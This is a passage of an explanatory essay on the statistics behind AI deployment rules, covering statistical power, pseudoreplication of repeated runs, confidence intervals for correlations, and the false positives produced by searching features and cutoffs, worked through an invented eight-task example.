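# Deployment rules drawn from a handful of tasks: statistical power and multiple comparisons

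## How a few tasks become a rule, and the statistics needed to judge it

A deployment rule specifies when to use a system or method. It usually pairs a measurable feature, such as task length, with a threshold at which the advice changes. Doctors use such rules to decide which patients should get a drug, and AI developers write them too. One published rule is to use a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents divide or check the work, only where a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time.

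Deployment rules often rest on a handful of tasks, because every task costs money to build, run and grade. A small sample has low statistical power, so it will often miss a real difference. A team that searches many features, thresholds and subgroups for a pattern is also making many comparisons, and some will look convincing by chance. Each problem makes the other worse, since chance patterns look most striking in small samples.

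### Eight tasks and a threshold

Suppose a team wants to know whether to add a planning tool to an AI agent that does office work. The team picks eight tasks and makes 100 runs on each without the tool and 100 with it. A run is one attempt by one system at one task. The numbers here are invented.

| Task | Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
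| A | 22% | 40% | +18 |
| B | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| C | 35% | 47% | +12 |
| D | 41% | 71% | +30 |
| E | 58% | 44% | −14 |
| F | 64% | 44% | −20 |
| G | 71% | 43% | −28 |
| H | 83% | 77% | −6 |

The tool helped on four tasks and hurt on four, and the average gain is zero. The team doesn't want to stop there, so it looks for a pattern in the features it happened to record (the number of files, the length of the instructions, the number of steps, and the agent's success rate without the tool). All four tasks where the agent succeeded less than 50% of the time without the tool improved, by 17 points on average, and the four where it succeeded more often got worse by the same average amount. The team therefore writes a rule to use the planning tool on tasks below 50%. It chose 50% because it is a round number, but any cutoff between 41% and 58% would have fit the data equally well.

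The rule is tempting partly because it is easy to explain why a struggling agent would need a plan and why a plan would get in the way of a competent one. If the effects had had the opposite signs, the team could have explained that too, by saying that only a competent agent can follow a plan.

The table might support three increasingly ambitious claims. The first is that the tool left average success on these eight tasks unchanged. The only uncertainty here is luck from run to run, which more runs will remove. The second is that the tool makes no difference on average to office tasks of this kind. For this claim the eight tasks are a sample, and another eight might have given a different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its treatment of AI testing on this view, with a test's questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. The third claim is the rule itself,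 which sorts tasks that nobody has tried yet. It holds only if the gain differs between two sorts of task in the population and the border between them lies roughly where the team drew it.

### Why more runs do not add tasks

The unit of analysis is what researchers sample independently and want a claim to generalise over. For a claim about new tasks, that unit is the task, so the team has eight units even though it has 1,600 runs.

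Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of an average score as (σ² + μ/R)/N, where N is the number of tasks, R is the number of runs on each, σ² is the variance between the tasks' true success rates, and μ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces the whole variance, including the σ²/N that remains however many times each task is run.

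The same split applies to gains and affects the team's confidence interval, a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The 95% interval for the average gain on office tasks of this kind extends about 17 points either side of zero. Unlimited runs on the same eight tasks would narrow that only to about 16. If the team instead pooled its runs as 800 independent attempts with the tool and 800 without, the interval would extend about 5 points either side. That is about right for a claim about these eight tasks, but less than a third of the width needed for any claim about new ones.

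Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on real data from 16 models and 99 programming problems, with five runs of each problem. The interval from pooled runs was about half as wide as it should have been for generalising to new problems. For the fixed set of 99, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because roughly 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs and pooling counts those stable differences in difficulty as noise. Unlimited reruns of the same problems would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

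Those percentages come from one benchmark, run at a setting that kept the models' randomness fairly low. In Miller's illustration, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, reruns can remove up to two-thirds of the variance, which narrows the interval by up to about 42%. The remaining variance depends on the number of tasks, and reruns can't reduce it.

Repeated runs are also essential for a claim limited to the tasks tested. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Results vary less in some other tests. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of model-task pairs gave identical results on every run at the least random setting. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for a fixed set of 500 software repairs, which found that detecting a 2-point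 gain takes about 9 runs per task and a 1-point gain about 36. But when the number of runs is fixed and new tasks cost nothing, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) finds that one run on each of many task variants gives the least variance. Zhou and colleagues find the same, but also consider the cost of new tasks. On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

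Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of the same few units as if they were independent units. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) give the example of a researcher who tests whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice by weighing the brain of one male and one female five times each. He has ten data points but only one animal of each sex. In 200 animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring, Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in only 22%; the rest gave too little information to tell.

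Whether repeated measurements count as independent evidence depends on the claim. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, points out that repeated measurements of one mouse can be independent evidence about that mouse, but become pseudoreplicates when the researcher draws a conclusion about mice in general. Likewise, the team's 1,600 runs are sound evidence about tasks A to H, but they provide only eight data points about office work.

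The trap is less obvious in AI testing, where researchers often summarise results by cell, meaning one combination of model and benchmark with a single score or gain. Five models on eight benchmarks make 40 cells, but for a claim about new benchmarks there are still only eight units, because the five cells for each benchmark share its quirks. Miller reports an example of such sharing in a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in a score).

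### P-values, power and the two kinds of mistake

Suppose the tool had helped on seven of the eight tasks. If it makes no difference, each task is a coin toss, and the probability that eight tosses split 7–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 18/256, or 0.07. That is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis of no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The team's actual 4–4 split has a p-value of 1. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-directional version of this test to check whether a version of a model that is cheaper to run has got worse, and counts only the questions on which the two versions disagree.

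Pseudoreplication, here counting reruns of the same task as independent evidence, invalidates the p-value. Kübler and colleagues show this with a limiting case in which a tool helps on five tasks, hurts on three, and gives the same outcome on every rerun. With one result per task, the p-value is 0.73. If we count 100 reruns of each task separately, the tally becomes 500 against 300 and the p-value falls below one in a hundred billion, even though the reruns add no information about the tool.

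Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p falls below 0.05, but they often misread p. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. A common error is to read p as the probability that there is no effect. The "every other assumption" in the definition of p also includes the important assumption that nobody chose this p-value for presentation because it was small (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

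A false positive is a declared effect that does not exist. The 0.05 convention limits that risk to 5% for a single test. A false negative is a real effect that the study misses. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. With eight tasks and the coin-toss test, the tool must help on all eight to get p below 0.05. If it truly helps on three-quarters of all office tasks, the probability that it helps on all eight is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. The power is therefore about 10%, and the team would miss a useful tool about nine times in ten.

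The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test. A team that tries many features has to consider the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding across all its tests. Corrections for multiple tests limit this rate.

Reaching the same power takes more data for a rule than for an average. For 80% power at the 5% level, Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect an average gain as n = 7.85 × s²/δ², where s is the standard deviation of the gains from task to task and δ is the gain to detect. In the team's table, s is about 20 points, so detecting an average gain of 10 points takes 32 tasks. Miller's own example, with different inputs, needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points.

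Miller does not deal with sorting rules, but the calculation can be extended to test whether the gain differs by 10 points between tasks below and above the threshold. Each side now holds half the tasks, which doubles the variance of its average, and the difference carries the variance of both sides. The total variance is therefore four times as large, and the requirement rises to 126 tasks. If the tool instead gains 10 points on one side and loses 10 on the other, the difference is 20 points and 32 tasks are enough, which is still four times what the team has. This also assumes that the team fixed the feature and the threshold before it saw any results. The test would establish only that the two groups differ, not that the threshold belongs at 50% rather than 35%.

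Subgroup analysis estimates an effect separately within parts of a sample. A deployment rule depends on an interaction test, which tests whether the effect differs between those parts or changes with a feature. Finding a significant effect of the tool on hard tasks and no significant effect on easy ones does not show that the effects differ. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two trials both find a difference of exactly 3, but with standard errors of 2 and 1, so their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Only the second result is significant, although the estimated effects are identical.

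### Finding a pattern and testing it

An ordinary test of the gap between the two halves of the team's table gives a p-value of about 0.002. This would be strong evidence if the team had chosen to split the table by success rate, with a cutoff near 50%, without looking at the gains. But the team made both choices because of the gains, which violates the test's assumption.

Researchers choose an exploratory analysis after seeing the data and fix a confirmatory analysis beforehand. The team's work so far is exploratory, which is a legitimate way to generate hypotheses, but it would be wrong to present the pattern as already tested. *Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to generate a hypothesis and confirm it with the same data.

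Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, argue that most published comparisons of statistical methods are exploratory, even when they look confirmatory. One of the claims they list that a confirmatory study could test, that method A is more robust in one setting and method B in another, has the same form as a deployment rule. A confirmatory study needs a precise hypothesis, a design and usually a written protocol before it begins. Repeating an exploratory study with a new random seed, or only swapping in other datasets, does not make it confirmatory.

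*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* disputes the distinction, arguing that reformers have never defined the two terms unambiguously and that the split cannot be justified on purely statistical grounds. This seems fair as a complaint about labels. A deployment rule leaves less room for dispute, because one can ask whether the same tasks were used to choose the threshold and to test it.

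### What different kinds of evidence can show

An analyst can calculate some limits without running an agent, such as how likely eight tasks are to fall into a clean pattern by chance, or how wide an interval must remain. To estimate a procedure's error rates, the analyst can simulate data in which the truth is known, apply the procedure thousands of times and count the mistakes. Those rates depend on the simulation's assumptions, which real tasks may violate.

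Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks, which record real agents on real tasks, to find what share of the tasks would have led to the same verdict on two systems as the full set. The share ranged from 15% on one benchmark to more than 95% on another. Huang states that these figures describe the past records and that claims about future tasks need a different model.

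To test the rule, the team needs tasks that it didn't use to choose the feature or the threshold. It would write down "below 50%, use the planning tool", then draw new office tasks both above and below 50% and run each with and without the tool. It needs both groups because a tool that helps on every task would also help below 50%, so that half of the rule would look right even though the threshold was useless.

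## What the mathematics says about eight or twelve tasks

When the team in the invented example split its eight tasks at 50%, it ignored how far each task lay from the cutoff. A correlation takes those distances into account. The coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (they rise together steadily). Across the eight tasks, the correlation between the agent's success rate without the planning tool and the gain from the tool is r = −0.75 (p = 0.03). A small part of this correlation is an artefact, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the success rate without the tool, so a rate that is high by luck also makes the gain look smaller.

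A correlation of −0.75 is much weaker support for a rule than it sounds, even if the team tried only one feature.

### The interval around a correlation

A sample correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, so near either end its sampling errors are lopsided and the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" fails. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by stretching the scale near the ends:

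z = artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On the new scale, the errors are roughly normal (bell-shaped), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent units. The calculation for r = 0.70 and eight tasks follows.

1. artanh(0.70) = 0.867.
2. The standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.447 = 0.877 either side, from −0.009 to 1.744.
3. Converting back with r = tanh(z) gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.94.

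So an observed correlation of 0.70 on eight tasks is compatible with both no relation and a nearly perfect one. With 12 tasks, the interval for the same correlation is 0.21 to 0.91. The team's own correlation of −0.75 has an interval from −0.95 to −0.10.

The formula does not include the number of runs. If a researcher ran five models on eight benchmarks and entered the 40 results as n = 40, the interval for r = 0.70 would wrongly narrow to between 0.50 and 0.83.

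The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, and that the two quantities are jointly normal, which implies a straight-line relation with even scatter around it. Success rates stop at 0 and 100% and often bunch there, and eight points are too few to check whether the data have this shape. The formula also assumes that nobody picked this correlation out of several because it was large. *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* points out that sample correlations are biased, but with eight tasks and a true correlation of 0.5, the bias is only about 0.03, which is small compared with the width of the interval.

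A rule also needs a threshold, which a correlation does not supply. The team could fit a straight line to its eight points and find where the predicted gain changes sign, which is at a success rate of 50.5%. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of two estimates, gives a 95% interval of 13% to 88% for that crossing point. The tasks' success rates range only from 22% to 83%, so the data are compatible with a threshold below all of them or above all of them.

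### What eight tasks can detect

The table shows the results of the same formulas for four sample sizes. The fourth column gives the power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level, and the fifth gives the power to detect one of 0.3 at the same level.

| Tasks | 95% interval if r = 0.70 | Smallest significant r | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 | Power if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
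| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 | 0.71 | 23% | 11% |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.58 | 38% | 15% |
| 29 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.37 | 80% | 35% |
| 85 | 0.57 to 0.79 | 0.21 | over 99% | 80% |

A feature whose true correlation with gains is 0.5 would be quite useful, since it would account for a quarter of the variance. A test on eight tasks would miss that correlation about three times in four. For the test to have 80% power, the true correlation would have to be about 0.85 with eight tasks, or about 0.73 with 12. I don't expect many features of a task to predict a tool's effect that well.

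Failing to find a correlation on eight tasks is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If the true correlation were 0.5, about one such study in nine would produce an estimate with the wrong sign.

### Why the significant results are too large

Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. With eight tasks, r must be at least 0.707 (rounded to 0.71 in the table) to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 41% too large (0.707/0.5 = 1.41), and the average significant estimate would be about 0.8. With 12 tasks, the minimum overstatement falls to 15%. If the true correlation is 0.3, a significant result on eight tasks overstates it by a factor of at least 2.4.

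Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a significant result can mislead, using terms that Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx introduced in 2000. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect's size, and a Type S (sign) error is an estimate in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin start with a plausible true effect D and the study's standard error s, then consider many hypothetical repetitions of the study. Among the significant results, they calculate how often the estimate has the wrong sign and by what factor it exaggerates the effect on average.

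When power is 80%, the average exaggeration is 12% and wrong signs almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs once it falls below about 10%. With eight tasks and a true correlation of 0.5, power is between those two levels, so the sign of a significant result would be reliable but its size would not. If the true correlation were 0.1, power would be about 6%, and roughly a quarter of significant results would have the wrong sign.

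One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios had found differences of around 1 point or less. Even a sample of nearly 3,000 is too small to measure a 1-point difference reliably, because the difference is tiny compared with the noise. If that were the true difference, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference about eightfold.

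The plausible effect has to come from outside the study. The team's own estimate of −0.75 is large partly because only large estimates get noticed. Taking that estimate as the truth gives a power of about 59%, while assuming a correlation of 0.3 gives 11%. Gelman and Carlin also reject the idea that reaching significance with a small sample is especially impressive. The small sample is a reason to expect the estimate to shrink.

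Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, disputes the value of these concepts. He argues that Type S errors are incoherent as a separate category, and that researchers can learn about inflated estimates from the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. In a reply below the post, Gelman still recommends the calculations, although he seldom uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results by significance. The dispute makes little difference here, because the 0.71 in the table is a critical effect size and the minimum overstatement of 41% follows directly from it.

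### How one task can make a correlation

Suppose seven tasks have these values for a feature and a gain, in arbitrary units: (1,1), (1,3), (3,1), (3,3), (2,2), (2,1) and (2,3). Both averages are 2. The products of each task's two differences from the averages add up to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the correlation r is 0.

Adding an eighth task at (8,8) raises the sum of products from 0 to 31.5, and the sums of squares become 35.5 for the feature and 37.5 for the gain. The correlation is 31.5/√(35.5 × 37.5) = 0.86, which is significant at the 1% level. Fisher's interval runs from 0.41 to 0.97, well above zero, even though the other seven tasks show no relation. The calculation assumes that the points form a bell-shaped cloud, but these form a cluster and one distant point.

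The distant task may reflect a real rise in gain with the feature, which the other seven tasks cover too narrow a range to show. Or it may be unusual in some other way. Only more tasks with feature values between 3 and 8, and above 8, could distinguish the two explanations.

Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the order, so the eighth task counts only as the highest, however far it is above the rest. In this example, that lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.36. Rank correlation also works when the relation is curved, as long as it keeps rising. But with only eight tasks, it must still reach about 0.74 to be significant. It doesn't correct for a biased choice of tasks or noisy measurements, and it can't locate a threshold because it discards the distances between values.

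The team's data contain no outlier as extreme as (8,8), but the result is still fragile. The rank correlation is −0.69, which is not significant. Leaving out task G changes the ordinary correlation from −0.75 to −0.70, and leaving out task H changes it to −0.86. With seven tasks, a correlation must be at least 0.75 in size to be significant, so leaving out any one of tasks A, C, E, F or G would make the result non-significant.

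### Narrow ranges and noisy scores

A correlation also depends on which tasks the team happened to include. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, and the spread of the feature is u times its spread in the population, a true correlation r becomes

r·u/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. If the team picks tasks of middling difficulty, halving the spread, the correlation among them is only 0.28, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 100 tasks instead of 29. Picking very easy and very hard tasks, which doubles the spread, raises the correlation to 0.76. The team can then detect a straight-line relation with fewer tasks, but the resulting r overstates how well the feature predicts gains on ordinary tasks, and the team has no data in the middle, where the threshold probably lies.

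Noise in the scores usually weakens a correlation. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between tasks. With 100 runs per task, luck accounts for about 4% of the variance in the team's success rates without the tool. With five runs, it would account for nearly half. If a feature were measured that badly, a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured quantity would shrink to 0.35, and the number of tasks needed for 80% power would rise from 29 to about 61.

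This is a good reason to repeat runs, and it is also why a weak correlation from tasks with few runs each is poor evidence that a feature is useless. The formula holds only if the errors in the two measurements are independent, and they aren't when the success rate without the tool and the gain are calculated from the same runs.

### Tasks as a random sample

The same limits apply to an average gain. For T tasks, each run k times with the tool and k times without, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the variance becomes

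σ²task/T + σ²run/(T·k)

Here σ²task is the variance of the true gain across tasks, and σ²run is the variance of the difference between one run with the tool and one without.

The next table shows how far a 95% interval extends either side of the average gain, in percentage points. It assumes that true gains have a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, and that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 66 points, which is close to what the team's success rates imply.

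| Runs per task, with and without the tool | 8 tasks | 12 tasks | 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±58 | ±44 | ±25 |
| 10 | ±24 | ±18 | ±10 |
| 100 | ±18 | ±13 | ±8 |
| Unlimited | ±17 | ±13 | ±7 |

The first ten runs on each task narrow the interval considerably, but further runs soon add little. Ten runs on each of 32 tasks give a narrower interval than unlimited runs on eight, and require fewer than half as many runs as the team made. Having only eight tasks also limits power. If the true average gain is 10 points, power can't exceed about 23%, however many runs the team makes.

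The standard deviation of 20 points is itself an estimate. If gains are normally distributed, its 95% interval from eight tasks runs from about 13 to 41 points. By Miller's formula, detecting an average gain of 10 points could then take anywhere from about 14 to about 130 tasks, so a small pilot study is an unreliable basis even for deciding how large the next study should be.

Psychologists met this problem in memory experiments, where every participant typically studies the same list of words but the researcher wants to generalise to other people and other words. Clark argued in 1973 that researchers who treated their words as the only words of interest would find effects specific to their list. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same mistake in studies that use a few faces or therapists, and suggest that it explains many failed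 replications. In statistical terms, these studies treat a random factor (one whose members are a sample from a larger set) as a fixed factor.

Judd and colleagues' model for repeated measurements also applies to tasks. Each task has its own difficulty and its own response to the tool. If the team runs every task with and without the tool, difficulty cancels out of the comparison, which makes paired designs efficient. The differences in response remain, and their variance is the σ²task in the formula. With a single run each way, the team can't separate those differences from chance variation between runs, but repeated runs let it estimate both.

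Ignoring the task term can make false positives far more common. Suppose the tool has no average effect on office tasks, but its effects on individual tasks vary by 20 points as above. A team that pools 800 runs with the tool and 800 without, and treats them as independent, will find a significant difference about half the time instead of 5% of the time. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports similar inflation in simulations, with false-positive rates at least 10 times the intended rate in extreme cases.

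One common remedy is to run two tests, one averaging over words (the participant test) and the other over participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* says that this improves on the participant test alone but still lets false positives exceed the intended rate. A better approach is a single statistical model that includes variation across both words and participants. For a team that tests several AI models on several tasks and wants to generalise to new models as well as new tasks, this means letting the effect vary by both model and task.

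*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example 40 participants responding to 40 words. That number does not apply to AI agents, whose effects and noise are different. But 1,600 observations spread over 40 words are far more informative about words in general than 1,600 spread over eight. For replications, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new sample of stimuli, often larger than the original.

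### Where the figure of 250 comes from

Researchers often cite 250 as the minimum sample size for estimating correlations. The figure comes from *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013), a study of when an estimate stops changing much as data accumulate. In one of Schönbrodt and Perugini's own datasets, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. It did not settle within 0.1 of its final value until participant 161.

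To study this, they simulated a population of a million cases with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples from it. They recalculated each sample's correlation after every new case, from the 20th to the 1,000th. They set a corridor of acceptable error around the true value and recorded the point after which each sample's estimate stayed inside it.

With a corridor of ±0.10, 80% of samples had settled by 252 cases when the true correlation was 0.1, by 238 when it was 0.2, by 143 when it was 0.5 and by 65 when it was 0.7. Schönbrodt and Perugini concluded that samples should approach 250 in typical research and that few situations justify fewer than 150. The figure of 250 depends on their choice of a ±0.10 corridor, 80% confidence and a typical correlation of 0.21, which was the average published effect in personality and social psychology.

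The paper said that the corridor had a constant width on Fisher's z scale, but a misplaced parenthesis made the original code measure it on the ordinary r scale. Schönbrodt published corrected code in *corEvol*, under the user name nicebread. On the z scale, the requirement is about 260 cases whatever the true correlation, because the standard error on that scale depends only on n. On the r scale, the original figures hold, apart from small differences due to random sampling, and the authors' published correction argues that this scale is the better choice anyway. The mistake therefore barely affects the advice for weak correlations. The choice of scale matters much more for strong ones: with a true correlation of 0.7, the requirement is 66 cases on the r scale and 261 on the z scale.

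Some purposes require fewer than 250 cases. A team that accepts an error of ±0.20 around a true correlation of 0.5 needs only about 35 cases at the same confidence. Staying inside the corridor as every later case is added is also a stricter requirement than being inside it when the study ends. For a single look, about 167 cases are enough for 80% of estimates to fall within ±0.10 of the true value on the z scale. R-bloggers' *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* explains that a team needs far fewer cases to learn whether a correlation is positive or negative than to estimate its size.

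Even getting the sign of a correlation right can require more tasks than most AI teams have. *Improving the stability of bivariate correlations using informative Bayesian priors* (2023) extended the simulation down to samples of 10. With a true correlation of 0.2, the estimate in one simulated study started at about 0.8, and in another it rose from −0.4 to 0.5 as the sample grew from 10 cases to 20. Getting the sign right 95% of the time required 66 cases when the true correlation was 0.2 and 269 when it was 0.1.

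The same simulations tested whether prior knowledge could make up for a small sample. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible beforehand. With a true correlation of 0.2, a moderately informative prior reduced the required sample from 66 cases to 35, and a highly informative one reduced it to 10 or fewer. But both priors were centred on the true correlation, which a real team would not know. The weakly informative prior, centred on zero, made almost no difference to how often the sign was right. A team with eight tasks can use earlier studies of similar tools, if sound ones exist, but its conclusion will then rest mainly on those studies.

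## What enumeration and simulation show about searching for a threshold

The intervals and power figures so far assume that the team chose one feature in advance and tested only that one. The team in the example recorded four features, looked at them all, and put the cutoff where the gains changed sign. Eight tasks are few enough to count exactly how often a search like this would find a cutoff even if none of the features were related to the gains.

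### Counting the orderings

A useless feature is one that has nothing to do with whether the tool helps. If we sort the eight tasks from the lowest value of the feature to the highest and mark each task + if the tool helped or − if it hurt, the four pluses and four minuses can appear in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 orders. If no two tasks have the same feature value, a useless feature is equally likely to produce any of these orders.

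A cutoff sorts the tasks perfectly only if all the pluses are at one end, as in ++++−−−− or −−−−++++. These are 2 of the 70 possible orders, or 2.9%.

Now allow one mistake. With the helped tasks at the low end, eight orders qualify:

- the perfect order, ++++−−−−
- four orders in which one helped task has strayed upwards: +++−+−−−, +++−−+−−, +++−−−+− and +++−−−−+
- three more in which one hurt task has strayed downwards: ++−++−−−, +−+++−−− and −++++−−−

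Another eight orders have the helped tasks at the high end, so a useless feature classifies at least seven tasks correctly in 16 of the 70 orders, or 23%. The table extends the count to two mistakes and to 12 tasks, of which the tool helped six and hurt six. The columns for ten features assume the features are useless and independent.

| Best cutoff gets right | 8 tasks, one feature | 8 tasks, ten features | 12 tasks, one feature | 12 tasks, ten features |
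|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2.9% | 25% | 0.2% | 2% |
| All but one, or better | 23% | 93% | 2.6% | 23% |
| All but two, or better | 77% | over 99% | 14% | 79% |

Adding four tasks makes a perfect pattern much less likely to arise by chance. The extra tasks help less if the team is willing to excuse one or two as exceptions, which is easy when each task has particular details that could explain a misfit.

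The same count shows how much searching for a cutoff inflates a rule's apparent accuracy. On average, the best cutoff on a useless feature gets 6.0 of the eight tasks right, or 75%, but it would be right on only 50% of new tasks if the tool helps on half of them. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, studied this problem in medical tests, where choosing the cutoff from the data can make a test look more accurate than it is.

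A useless feature is least likely to separate the tasks perfectly when the tool helped on half of them and hurt on the other half. If the tool had helped on seven tasks and hurt on one, a useless feature would separate them perfectly in 2 orders out of 8, or 25% of the time. Ties make a perfect separation by chance less likely, because a cutoff can't separate two tasks with the same value. The count also treats each plus and minus as certain. In the team's data, the gains on tasks B and H are only about one standard error from zero, so another 100 runs could easily change either sign and break the perfect separation.

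### Many features and the family-wise error rate

The figures for ten features come from a general formula. If each of m independent tests has a probability α of a false positive, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^m

For a perfect cutoff on eight tasks, α is 2/70, so the chance that at least one of ten useless, independent features produces such a cutoff is 1 − (68/70)¹⁰ = 25%. At the conventional α of 0.05, the family-wise error rate is 40% for ten tests and 64% for 20. If the team's four features were useless and independent, they would have had an 11% chance of producing a perfect cutoff and a 65% chance of producing one that was right on at least seven tasks.

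Real features are rarely independent. Tasks with many files tend to have long instructions and many steps, so those three features may rank the tasks in much the same order. If the three rankings were identical, testing all three features would carry no more risk of a false positive than testing one. When each of m tests has an error rate of α, the family-wise rate must lie between α and m × α, whatever the correlation. For ten tests at 0.05, that range is 5% to 50%, and if the features are positively correlated, the rate usually falls between 5% and the 40% given by the formula for independent tests.

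With four features, the team's risk was probably somewhat below 11%. But the number of recorded features can understate how many rules a team considered. Ten features make 45 pairs, so a team that considers combinations such as "many files and short instructions" has many more chances of a match.

### Searching for the cutoff with a p-value

So far, a cutoff has counted as a success only if it separated helped tasks from hurt ones. A more common search uses effect sizes. The analyst tries every possible cutoff, tests the difference in effects between the two sides each time, and reports the cutoff with the smallest p-value.

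Cancer researchers have often used this method to decide what level of a tumour marker should count as high. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, summarised the case he and three colleagues had made against it in 1994. The search raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%, and a reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a true p-value of about 0.05. Altman also objected that the chosen cutoff has no clinical meaning and that the analysis gives no information about the shape of the relation. In a few recent issues of one journal, he found three studies that had used the method or probably had. In one of them, correction raised the p-value for one marker from 0.0224 to 0.29 and for another from 0.0028 to 0.06.

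Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated the problem on data from 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. The search produced a cutoff of 10.7%, with a p-value of 0.007. They then shuffled the marker values among the patients at random, which destroyed any real connection with survival, and repeated the search. They did this 100 times and got a significant result 44 times. In 1,000 simulated studies of 100 patients each, with no real effect, they got a significant result 43% of the time.

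The remedy is to judge the best cutoff against the best cutoffs that chance produces. Statisticians call the best value from such a search a maximally selected statistic. In 1982, Rupert Miller and David Siegmund worked out its large-sample behaviour for the chi-square test, which compares counts above and below a cutoff. Lausen and Schumacher (1992), in *Maximally Selected Rank Statistics*, developed a version based on ranks. Holländer and colleagues used a correction built on this work:

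p_corrected = φ(z)(z − 1/z) ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the normal score that matches the smallest p-value, φ is the height of the bell curve at z, and ε is the share of patients at each end whose values the search skips as cutoffs. In the breast cancer data, p = 0.007 gives z = 2.70. With ε = 0.1, the corrected p-value is 0.12, so the result is no longer significant. When Holländer and colleagues applied the correction to their 100 shuffled datasets, the number of significant results fell from 44 to 5.

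If ε is 0.1, z has to reach 3.05 instead of the usual 1.96. A z of 3.05 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002, which is what the team got when it compared the two halves of its table. Even in a large study, correcting for the cutoff search alone would make that p-value borderline, and the team also chose among four features.

The formula is a large-sample approximation and isn't reliable for eight tasks. But the eight gains can be assigned to the tasks in only 40,320 ways, so a computer can try them all, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often the result is at least as good as the real one. If each repetition searches all four features, this method also accounts for the correlations between them.

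Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation*, found that cross-validation also gives roughly the right error rate. It chooses the cutoff on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and repeats this until every case has been classified by a cutoff chosen without it. A simpler option is to set the cutoff without looking at the outcomes, and Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, pointed out that splitting at the median or into three groups of equal size avoids the problem in this way. The median success rate in the team's data is 49.5%, so if the team had committed in advance to a median split on that feature, it would have arrived at almost the same rule with much better evidence.

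### Cutoffs that move from sample to sample

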